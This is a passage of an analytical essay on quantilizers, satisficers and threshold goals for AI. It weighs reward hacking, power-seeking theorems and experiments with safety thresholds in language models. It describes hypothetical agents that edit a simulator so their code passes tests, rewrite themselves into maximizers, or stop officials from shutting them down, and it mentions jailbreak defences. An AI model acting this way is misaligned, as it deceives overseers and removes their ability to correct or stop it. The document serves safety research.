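Because the agent discards everything outside the top fraction q, it has to scale up the remaining probabilities to make them sum to 1. The scaling factor is 1/q. An action with base probability D(a) therefore ends up with a probability of at most D(a)/q, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. If c(a) is the harm an action does, which is never negative, it follows that:

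expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution)/q

Suppose one in 10,000 actions in the base distribution causes £1 million of damage and the rest cause none, so the expected damage is £100. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most £10,000, even if the proxy ranks the harmful action first. A maximizer would then choose that action every time and cause £1 million of damage. The designer doesn't need to know which action is harmful or how the proxy goes wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

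An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the effect of q. A model gives answer A 49 per cent of the time, answer B 49 per cent of the time and answer C 2 per cent of the time. The answers' true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed score ranks C first, then A, then B. The model's average acceptability is 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets 0.88, because it mostly gives A. With q = 0.1 it gives C a fifth of the time and gets 0.80. With q = 0.02 it always gives C and gets 0.40, the same as a maximizer.

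The protection this bound gives depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one in a million actions drawn from it would kill everyone, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have up to a one in 10,000 chance of choosing such an action, which few people would accept for a routine task. The bound also weakens over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI's post lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

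Carey points out that the guarantee, which concerns performance as well as harm, also requires a limit on how much good the proxy leaves out. Without that limit, the base distribution might look acceptable on average only because some actions have great benefits that the proxy misses, and these offset equally great harms from other actions. The quantilizer could then drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. In this case, imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee.

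Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score measured only how far it leaned forward. The maximizer leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task did much better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task where the theory guaranteed their performance. So in these experiments, most of the benefit came from imitating people, and ranking their actions by the score added little.

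One objection is that a quantilizer may not limit consequences much. It closely resembles a perfect optimizer that can use only log₂(1/q) bits to describe its plan, or about ten bits for q = 1/1,000, and a short instruction can start a very powerful process. In a long list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 1,000 belongs to the top thousandth, so an optimizer could identify such a plan by its position on the list, using about ten bits. Conversely, if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, a ten-bit plan has a probability of roughly one in 1,000, and the quantilizer can find it.

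This objection works against a quantilizer that draws its plans from all possible computer programs. It is weaker if the base distribution consists of ordinary human actions, where a dangerous plan can be extremely rare even if its description is short. The bound therefore still holds, but more depends on the choice of base distribution. Building a quantilizer is a separate problem, and a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training one as an open problem.

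### How pressure returns at the threshold

Most agents with a threshold wouldn't choose at random. An agent under a floor constraint, for example, still maximizes. Suppose the minimum for health is 10, and each unit of health above it lowers the total preference satisfaction the agent can achieve by one unit. If a person is at 12, the agent gains two units by letting her fall to 10, and it stops there only because of the constraint. The agent may leave people well above the minimum if their health doesn't lower the total, but whenever the floor affects its choice, it leaves them exactly at the minimum.

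An agent that aims exactly for the threshold leaves no room for measurement error. If the minimum health level is 10, and the agent adjusts each person's health until the measure reads 10, then about half of the people will truly be below the minimum if the measure is too high as often as it is too low. A designer could require a reading of 12 to protect them, but the agent would then aim for 12, and anyone whose reading was more than two units too high would still fall short.

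An agent that looks for the easiest way across a threshold does worse still. Suppose that, among the 1,000 options with normal errors, those that do more good take more effort. An agent that wants the least effort for a proxy of at least 1.41 will pick the passing option with the lowest true value, which passes because of a large error in its favour. On average, that option has a true value of about −0.9, compared with 0 for a random choice and 2.3 for maximizing the proxy. Maximizing works well with these moderate errors, so the damage comes entirely from minimizing effort at the threshold. If effort were unrelated to true value, the agent's choice would be as good on average as a random passing option, with a true value of 1.1.

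Training a language model can create the same incentive. Developers often reward a model for high scores and penalize it for departing from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high average scores at almost no penalty while being no better than the original. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous error. Capping the benefit from the score makes it more like a threshold, but this can worsen the problem if the penalty remains. Once the model has most of the capped benefit, it gains more by reducing the penalty, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that it gives up its real improvements to do so.

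*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of scores that includes some heavy-tailed ones. Best-of-n picks from n sampled answers, so it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, much like a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

A more capable agent might also create errors instead of searching for them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens those limits. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium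 under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that above some level of capability, an agent benefits from using some of its resources to degrade the evaluation. A threshold limits how much the agent needs to tamper, but the grid could fail even if the agent tampered only enough to pass.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a general result that seems to cover threshold targets. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed goal that can rank outcomes as tied. On a threshold target, an enormous number of outcomes tie for first place. Their model breaks ties by a fixed order unrelated to what people want. Under their conditions, the agent causes a catastrophe unless its goal contains an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. A key assumption is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, or only about those in the same cluster. This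 is probably too pessimistic for a list of minimums that covers health, safety and political freedom. But pursuing a goal with many tied outcomes may still be unsafe, even though random behaviour is safe in their model. A designer who relies on a threshold should therefore pay at least as much attention to how the agent chooses among acceptable outcomes as to the list of minimums.

### Finding the point where optimization turns harmful

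In the example with ten faulty options, a threshold of 3 worked well and a threshold of 10 was useless, so a designer would need to know in advance where the score stops being informative. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this is impossible for general-purpose AI. That point depends on the tail of the error, which is the difference between the proxy and the true goal. Nobody can calculate the tail, because the true goal can't be written down mathematically. They consider it plausible that strong optimization turns harmful by default, and they call for limiting it, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

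A limit of this kind can help in principle. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: even when a proxy can contain very little information, there is some proxy that does better than no optimization if it is optimized by a limited amount, although full optimization leads to catastrophe. The proof gives no general way to find that amount. Maier and colleagues' safety margin has the same difficulty, because it has to be measured from a point they say nobody can locate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open the related question of when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learned.

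People can sometimes find the turning point by experiment, though. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates it for methods such as best-of-n, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six combinations where high scores were misleading, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points. Both methods require someone who can check the true value, which is fairly easy for a computer program with tests and much harder for a person's real opportunity to take part in politics.

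Such checks are also valid only for the range they cover. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top thousandth of scores has almost no visible effect until the agent compares about a thousand options. Their tests on public data used 32 answers per question, so the rarity of failures there is weak evidence about much stronger optimization. *Embedded Agency* argues that errors from deliberate manipulation are especially hard to see under weak optimization, because they may not appear until the system is powerful enough to produce them. The claim by Maier and colleagues is therefore right beyond the tested range but too strong within it.

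This suggests keeping a threshold within the range of scores that people have checked against the truth, and checking again when a more capable agent starts to produce new kinds of options. However, the minimums in a list of capabilities depend on what people are owed, so they may not fall within that range. If they lie above it, the agent can meet them only by optimizing into the region where the score is misleading.

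The example with 1,000 options shows how narrow the range of useful thresholds can be. Suppose again that justice requires a true value of at least 1, and that the designer wants to be 95 per cent sure of it. With normal errors, an option needs a proxy of about 4.3, close to the highest of all 1,000. But if ten options have heavy-tailed errors, roughly four in five of the options at or above that level are faulty. A lower threshold would let through too many options with true values below 1, and a higher one would let through almost only faulty options. Under normal errors, four independent measurements of each option would lower the required proxy to about 2.2, leaving much more room below the region where faulty options dominate.

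## Whether an agent with a threshold goal stops there

In the examples so far, the agent picked from a fixed set of options. A capable agent can also write software, copy itself or edit its own code, and some of these ways of reaching a modest goal are extreme.

### Meeting the goal by becoming a maximizer

Suppose an agent cares about a quantity U and accepts any plan whose expected U reaches a target. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that such a satisficer has an easy way to succeed, which is to turn itself into a maximizer of U. The argument starts from a comparison:

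E[U, if the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if the agent satisfices U]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less, so becoming a maximizer can't lower a satisficer's expected U (unless others punish it for being a maximizer). Suppose some complicated plan would reach the target. A satisficer that can edit its own code could turn itself into a maximizer with one simple edit and leave the maximizer to work out the plan. Armstrong concludes that, without very good rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

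The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable plan whenever any plan is, but not that the agent will choose it. If the agent would also reach its target by staying as it is, it has at least two acceptable plans, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it chooses. Armstrong concludes that the agent is likely to become a maximizer by assuming that it prefers the easier plan.

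A commenter called BruceyB found a case where the agent has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her prospects are therefore:

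- as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer reaches 9, so Sally rewrites herself.

She needs the rewrite because she makes each decision separately. If she could settle on a whole plan before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9. She would still be a satisficer but would behave exactly like a maximizer. She also needs the rewrite because her target of 9 is the most that anyone can expect from this show. With a target of 8.5, she would not need it.

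A threshold agent behaves like a maximizer when its target is close to the best it can achieve. Nussbaum's list is so demanding that an agent told to secure everything on it today might find no plan that would succeed. The obvious fallback is to get as close as possible, which is maximization.

Another commenter worried more about delegation than self-editing. An agent that must raise a region's schooling to a minimum could launch a program that builds as many schools as possible. The agent stops at the minimum, but the program continues unless the agent switches it off, and a goal that concerns only schooling gives the agent no reason to do that. Armstrong agrees that a rule against becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar" is very tricky to code. For example, a machine that copies itself could be extremely dangerous without being close to a maximizer.

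### Three agents that people call satisficers

Much of the disagreement below Armstrong's post comes from the word "satisficer", which commenters use for agents that behave quite differently. With a quantity U and a target t, they are:

- **The contented agent**, which accepts any plan with E[U] ≥ t. This is Armstrong's satisficer.
- **The capped maximizer**, which picks the plan with the highest E[min(U, t)], so that anything above t adds nothing.
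- **The probability maximizer**, which picks the plan with the highest chance that U is at least t.

One commenter separated the contented agent from the capped maximizer with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected value is 10. With a target of 9, it compares with some other plans as follows:

| Plan | Expected number | Expected number, capped at 9 | Probability of at least 9 |
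| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The gamble | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The contented agent accepts the gamble as readily as nine certain paperclips, although the gamble will almost surely leave it with nothing. The gamble is almost worthless to the capped maximizer. The probability maximizer also prefers nine certain paperclips, but it would take the gamble over eight certain ones, because only the gamble could reach the target.

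An agent that minimizes the expected total shortfall is a capped maximizer, because each person's shortfall is t − min(level, t). An agent that maximizes the expected number of people above the threshold is a probability maximizer, because that expected number is the sum of each person's probability of being above the threshold. A designer who tells an AI to do as well as it can on either target has therefore built a maximizer, although its score has a ceiling.

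### Why more certainty is always worth something

An agent never quite reaches that ceiling, because it can't be certain that it has succeeded. Its sensors might be faulty, or a drought might undo its work next year. Suppose that each extra round of checks and safeguards removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The chance of success rises from 99 per cent to 99.9, then to 99.99. Each round gains a tenth as much as the one before, but nothing in the goal offsets even a tiny gain. A probability maximizer would therefore use any amount of resources and take any amount of control to get it, if it had no better use for them. The capped maximizer does the same as long as it might fall short. Armstrong describes such an agent obsessively counting the paperclips it has already made.

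An agent that must secure a list of capabilities for everyone can have a lot of risk left to reduce, even when each capability is very secure. Ten capabilities for eight billion people make 80 billion person-capability pairs. If each pair is 99.9 per cent secure in a given year, about 80 million will still fail. At 99.9999 per cent, about 80,000 will. On the strict reading, everyone must have every minimum. If failures are independent, even a 50 per cent chance of achieving this in a given year would require a failure rate of about one in 115 billion per pair. To have the same chance over a whole century, the agent would have to cut the yearly failure rate to a hundredth of that.

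In reality, a war or an epidemic can push millions of people below a threshold together, so failures aren't independent, and control over such common causes is especially valuable. If a war has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking out each year and would push a billion people below the threshold for one capability each, preventing it keeps a million person-capability pairs above the threshold each year on average. The agent could try to prevent the war by mediating between governments or by taking over their armies, and it would expect a higher score from whichever method is more likely to work.

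Nussbaum's list offers some protection because it includes taking part in politics. An agent that seized power would push everyone below that minimum, so it would fail the strict test, and the number of people with all ten capabilities would drop to zero. Counting person-capability pairs protects people less. The takeover would remove eight billion pairs, but the total would still rise if the agent also gave two billion people five capabilities each that they would otherwise have lacked. The agent might also gain a lot of influence while leaving elections formally intact, in which case the measure of political capability might not change.

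A designer could instead fix the level of certainty, for instance by letting the agent accept any plan that keeps an expected 99 per cent of people above the threshold. This agent would reject the paperclip gamble and could stop at 99 per cent. However, a drastic plan that achieves 99.99999 per cent would also be acceptable, so safety again depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans.

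Requiring the agent to stay above the threshold forever doesn't help much either. Armstrong points out that an agent that must never let its expected value fall below the target could blind itself or switch itself off once it got there, because its estimate can't fall without new information. Similarly, an AI responsible for keeping people's capabilities secure might stop surveying those whose lives could have got worse.

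### Many thresholds as one

A commenter objected that Armstrong's argument fails for an agent with several targets, since maximizing one quantity could ruin the others. Armstrong replied that several targets reduce to one. If the agent wants U₁ to exceed N₁ and U₂ to exceed N₂, it can look at whichever margin is smaller:

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

It then requires E[U₃] > 0, and it can meet that requirement by becoming a maximizer of U₃.

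This single requirement is stricter than the original two. Suppose a coin toss decides whether health ends up 10 above its minimum and education 8 below, or the reverse. Each has an expected margin of 1, so both original requirements hold, but the smaller margin is always −8, so the single requirement fails. To reproduce the original requirements, the agent must take expectations before the minimum and require that min(E[U₁] − N₁, E[U₂] − N₂) be positive. With that correction, the reduction works for any number of thresholds, including 80 billion.

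An agent that only checks whether the smallest margin is positive also avoids weighing one capability against another, because measuring health in different units can't change a margin's sign. If the agent goes on to maximize the smallest margin, though, the units determine which margin is smallest, so the designer has to weigh the capabilities against each other.

The commenter accepted the reduction but replied that a long list changes what a maximizer would do. The more things a goal covers, the more likely it is that harming something it leaves out would also harm something it includes. For example, Nussbaum's list has no separate entry for privacy, but an agent would struggle to abolish privacy without damaging people's friendships and political lives. The commenter suggested that neglecting something might become exponentially harder as the list grows, but offered no proof.

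This is a good reason to prefer ten capabilities to one, if the agent's measures are decent. But it supports any broad goal, with or without thresholds. An AI that maximized people's preferences would cover at least as many things, so a long list gives a threshold target no advantage over preference maximization.

### Turner's result on power-seeking

Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself or builds a maximizer may tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result about this tendency in a wide range of agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. By seeking power, they roughly mean moving to a position from which the agent can reach more outcomes.

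They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. The player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and end up with either an apple or a cherry. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random, with equal chances, among the outcomes worth at least a threshold. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3, so two of the three always pass. The values can go to the outcomes in six ways:

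| Value of dying | Ways to assign the other values | Satisficer's chance of surviving | Maximizer's chance of surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

For the satisficer, survival is more likely than death in two of the six cases and equally likely in the other four. Averaged over all six, the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time. The maximizer and an agent that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random have the same average, so the threshold makes no difference to it. The agents survive more often than they die because survival leads to two outcomes and death to only one, and this tendency gets stronger as survival leads to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of tendency for every agent whose choices depend only on the expected value of outcomes, provided that the larger set of options contains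 relabelled copies of the smaller one.

The satisficer in this result picks a random outcome and then steers towards it competently. This is very different from behaving randomly, as Turner and Tadepalli note, because turning a steering wheel at random won't take anyone to a random destination. "Tend to" here means "for most ways of reassigning the same values to different outcomes", so a goal that favours ending a famine counts equally with one that favours causing it. Turner and Tadepalli say the result isn't a concern if the AI shares human interests, or if changing its goal wouldn't redirect its choices.

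A designer who gives an AI a list of capabilities is choosing its goal rather than drawing one at random. If the AI ends up with exactly that goal, the other ways of assigning the values don't matter much. They matter more if training might leave it with a different goal nobody intended.

### How far the result reaches

The result on satisficers extends an earlier theorem about optimal agents, by Turner and others. Thorstad (2026) criticizes that theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so facts about what it would do with rearranged values reveal little about its behaviour. Another is that preferring more options falls far short of disempowering humanity. Nearly everyone finds money useful, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

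Thorstad also describes how a designer could trick the agents in the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same and not be tempted, but if so, the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

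The Dreamland argument seems right as a criticism of using the theorem to forecast behaviour. It also applies to a satisficer that picks with equal probability among the outcomes that pass its threshold. If all three Pac-Man outcomes pass, the agent survives two times in three. If we count a red apple and a green apple as separate outcomes, it survives three times in four, although neither the game nor the agent's values have changed.

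Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism and defends part of the claim. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected value, which covers the capped maximizer and the probability maximizer but not the contented agent. On Tarsney's definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney proves that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to favour some forms of this power, but that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict their choices.

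The second proof is directly relevant to thresholds because agents with different standards want different kinds of power. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes from one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 3/12.

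| Agent | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can favour one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1) | 1 | 0.92 |

If an agent had to meet every minimum on the capability list, very few of the outcomes open to it would satisfy its goal at first, so it would want the power to bring one of them about. Once nearly everyone was above the minimums, the goal would be easier to satisfy, and the agent would want power mainly to guard against disasters.

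Tarsney expects most expected-value maximizers to be tempted by near-absolute power if they have a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. In a world where many strong actors limit each other's power, knowing that power is useful helps much less in predicting what an agent will do. Tarsney leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like randomly chosen goals.

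### A modest goal that people might obstruct

An agent with a small goal can still come into conflict with people. Suppose an AI has to vaccinate a single village, and health officials who distrust it are considering switching it off. Its surest plan might include preventing them from doing so. It would have the same reason to prevent this if it had to vaccinate ten villages or a thousand, because the conflict comes from the officials' ability to stop it.

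The ceiling on its score does affect how large a risk it will take. Let p be its chance of success if it leaves people in control and q its chance if it takes control, and suppose that people shut it down for good if it tries and fails. If the attempt works with probability s, a probability maximizer makes the attempt only if:

s × q > p, or s > p/q

With p at 99 per cent and q at 99.99 per cent, the attempt has to be at least 99.01 per cent likely to work. An agent without a ceiling might expect 1,000 times as much value with control as without it, and would then try even with a one in 1,000 chance of success. A threshold agent that is close to its goal is therefore much harder to tempt. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested that a satisficer might prefer to make modest demands because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition.

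This protection is weak when the goal is still far off. If p is only 20 per cent, an attempt with a 21 per cent chance of working is worthwhile. The protection also weakens as the agent becomes more capable and s approaches 1. A powerful agent with large shortfalls still to remove is therefore dangerous, and an advanced AI given Nussbaum's list today would be in that position.

Conflict isn't inevitable, because power doesn't always come at someone else's expense. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each is so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. People defer less readily about who runs their hospitals or governments. An AI would presumably meet less obstruction if people had agreed to its thresholds, but it would still have a reason to prevent them from changing their minds.

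### Aspiration sets

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design an agent that leaves room for an explicit choice among acceptable plans. Its designer picks several measures and specifies an aspiration set, which is a region where the expected totals of these measures should land. The region might require that an expected 95 to 100 per cent of people have enough food and 90 to 100 per cent have schooling, at a cost between zero and some budget. The agent treats none of these measures as something to maximize. It works like this:

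1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates a feasibility set for each situation. This contains every combination of expected totals that some course of action could achieve from there. (To save computation, it uses a simpler shape inside this set, built from one more reference policy than there are measures.)
2. It selects some candidate actions and gives each its own aspiration, which must be feasible after that action. It also gives them probabilities, so that the average of their aspirations lies within the current one.
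3. It draws an action, takes it and observes the result.
4. It gives the new situation an aspiration that is feasible there, chosen so that the average over all possible results fits the aspiration of the action it took. Then it returns to step 2.

The agent passes forward only feasible aspirations, so it can always continue. If its model is correct, the expected totals are certain to be in the original set.

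Suppose an agent has three weeks to bring clean water to villages, and its aspiration is an expected total of 12 villages. Each week it can run a small project, which always reaches 2 villages, or a large one, which has a three-quarters chance of reaching 8 and otherwise reaches none. The large project reaches 6 on average, so the expected total over three weeks can be anything from 6 to 18.

The last two weeks can add between 4 and 12 villages in expectation. Starting with a small project therefore allows expected totals from 6 to 14, and starting with a large one allows 10 to 18. Both ranges contain 12, so the agent can choose on other grounds, such as safety, which might favour the small project. If it does the small project, it has 10 villages left to add in two weeks. Another small project in the second week would allow only 4 to 8, so the agent runs a large one, which allows 8 to 12.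 Because 10 is the midpoint of that range, the agent sets its target for the final week at the midpoint of that week's range, which is 4, whether the large project succeeds or fails. In the final week it tosses a fair coin to choose between the small and the large project. The expected total is 2 + 6 + 4 = 12.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each run. In this example, the agent reaches at least 12 villages only about 66 per cent of the time, partly because it doesn't try to make up for a failed project. Dima and colleagues offer a partial remedy: using the probability of an event as a measure. A designer could then require at least a 95 per cent chance that a given village has water. The agent would have no reason to raise that chance to 99.9 per cent, as a probability maximizer would.

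Landing in the set doesn't make an agent moderate, either. If an agent tosses a coin once at the start to decide between running three small projects and three large ones, its expected total is also 12. If the measure is river levels, an agent could reach a sensible average by mixing floods with droughts. The safety of the design therefore depends on the criteria that guide the choices the goal leaves open.

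Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could stay close to what people normally do in similar tasks, keep the variance of its results low, or avoid situations with a high disordering potential. Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or wanted to. When each action has only one possible outcome, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could produce. A position with 8 possible futures scores 3 bits, and one with 1,024 scores 10 bits. Avoiding such situations comes close to penalizing power in Turner's sense.

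The agent makes worse-scoring actions exponentially less likely rather than strictly minimizing these scores, because Dima and colleagues worry that optimizing an imperfect safety measure would cause the usual problems. If each extra bit multiplies an action's odds by e^(−0.5), the agent picks the 10-bit position over the 3-bit one about 3 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable for a single choice, but over a hundred such choices the agent would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking the more powerful position at least once. A designer would therefore need a much heavier penalty for long tasks.

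Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't directly cover an agent like this, because the agent's choices depend on more than the expected value of outcomes. That removes one argument for expecting the agent to seek power, but doesn't show that the criteria work. Dima and colleagues present them as heuristics.

The algorithm also requires a finite world in which no situation recurs, and an agent that can observe everything relevant and knows the probability of every result of every action. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, but a real society has far too many to list. Dima and colleagues report that early experiments with learned estimates look promising when there is a single measure. Even then, the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the agent's model. If the model left out what a delegated program does after the task ends,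 the agent could reach its aspiration set and still leave a maximizer running.

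## Experiments with thresholds in language models

Several research groups have built thresholds into language models and measured the effects. Their thresholds apply to scores for qualities such as harmlessness, or to abstract quantities in a simulation, and none use a list of human capabilities. The experiments therefore test the shape of a target, not its content. The shapes include a floor constraint, a threshold that triggers a correction, a reward with a ceiling, and a range that an agent must stay within.

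### A floor on harmlessness

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) tests SITAlign, a method that maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The paper calls this satisficing, after Simon, although the method still maximizes the main score.

Chehade and colleagues began with a pilot experiment. A small open model wrote 20 responses to each prompt from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored the responses for harmlessness. The scores ran from −36 to 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal bins and asked GPT-4, a larger model from OpenAI, which responses were harmless. The harmless share rose with the score and was over 90 per cent among responses that scored −12 or more. They concluded that a response needs to reach a threshold such as −12, but that raising its score further is often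 unnecessary.

A minimum of −12 is fairly lax, since up to one in ten responses that pass may still be harmful. Such a threshold also depends on the judge. Chehade and colleagues suggest using GPT-4 to choose the threshold and refining it with human feedback where available. If GPT-4 doesn't detect some kind of harm, the threshold will be too low for it, and tests that use GPT-4 won't reveal the problem.

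SITAlign works while the model writes, so it needs no retraining. For each token (a word or part of a word), it does the following:

1. It takes ten candidates for the next token from the model.
2. For each candidate, it estimates how the finished response would score on every measure.
3. It gives each measure with a threshold a weight, which is zero if the expected score is high enough and otherwise grows with the gap.
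4. It chooses a token, favouring those with a high weighted total that the model was already likely to write.

The weights serve the same purpose as the extra weights that Wojtowicz and colleagues derived for people at their floor. SITAlign approximates its weights to save time, so it can miss the threshold. The threshold also applies to an average over the possible next tokens. If half the probability is on tokens that lead to a score of −2 and half on tokens that lead to −22, the average is −12 and the choice meets the threshold.

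In the main experiments, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with a baseline model's. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the method's response was at least as good. On the safety dataset, SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores by 22.3 per cent on the win-tie rate for helpfulness. On another dataset, where the threshold was for humour, the gain in helpfulness was about 10 per cent.

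However, SITAlign's responses were less harmless than the weighted-sum method's. The researchers had set the threshold at a 50 per cent win-tie rate for harmlessness, which corresponded to a score of −12. Ties count as successes, so at that rate GPT-4 found the response less harmless than the baseline's in half the comparisons. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved a little and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

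The comparison therefore doesn't show that thresholds avoid the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of the gain probably comes from accepting less harmlessness, which a designer could also do by changing the weights in a weighted sum. SITAlign's more interesting advantage is that its weights change from prompt to prompt. One fixed pair of weights can't suit both a question about baking, which may need no weight on harmlessness, and a question about poisons, which may need a lot.

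Helpfulness had no threshold, so these results don't show what happens when a system stops at "good enough" on its main goal. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether their approach reduces reward over-optimization.

### A threshold that triggers a correction

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models that reason in writing before they answer questions about images and text. Training models to reason this way can weaken their safety. On one benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, attacks succeeded 69 per cent of the time against a reasoning model and 19 per cent against the model it was built from.

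The SafeThink method uses a separate safety model to score the reasoning after each step, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is 0 or more, the reasoning continues. If the score is negative, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. Correcting the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe.

Ghosal and colleagues tested six open models on four jailbreak benchmarks. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 flagged any one of three responses. They also measured accuracy on mathematical problems with images, to see whether the defences damaged the models' reasoning. Their averages were:

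| Defence | Successful attacks | Reasoning accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Cutting the reasoning short (ZeroThink) | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Cutting the reasoning short (LessThink) | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| A fixed safety phrase at the start (ZS-SafePath) | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink leaves the reasoning alone when it is already above the threshold, which probably explains why accuracy hardly changed. The fixed phrase at the start affects every question, dangerous or not, and lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points. But the two methods use different phrases as well as different triggers, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

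The phrase mattered. Ghosal and colleagues also tried sampling up to 20 alternative steps without it and keeping the safest, but on the three models they tested this way, even the safest step stayed below the threshold. With the phrase, two samples were enough to reach it. A threshold can't help a system that has no passing options, so something else has to produce some.

The researchers chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks, so the results may be better than they would be against unfamiliar attacks. Among phrases that make safe reasoning likely enough, they look for the one that changes the model's behaviour least. This is a sensible rule for any threshold agent, and it is similar to the suggestion by Dima and colleagues that an agent choosing among acceptable plans should stay close to what people normally do.

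### The best reward with an upper limit

Chehade, Ghosal and their colleagues leave the model's training unchanged. Developers can also put the threshold into the reward, and there is a theorem about the best way to do it.

The theorem concerns models that pay the usual penalty for departing from the original, or base, model, which helps to keep their text sensible. For each prompt, the model chooses the probabilities of its responses so as to maximize:

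expected reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities match the base model's and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is simple:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that a truthful reward can be a poor choice under this penalty. In their example, the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one the other 10 per cent. The user gets a utility of 1 from the left-leaning answer and 2 from the neutral one, and β is 1.

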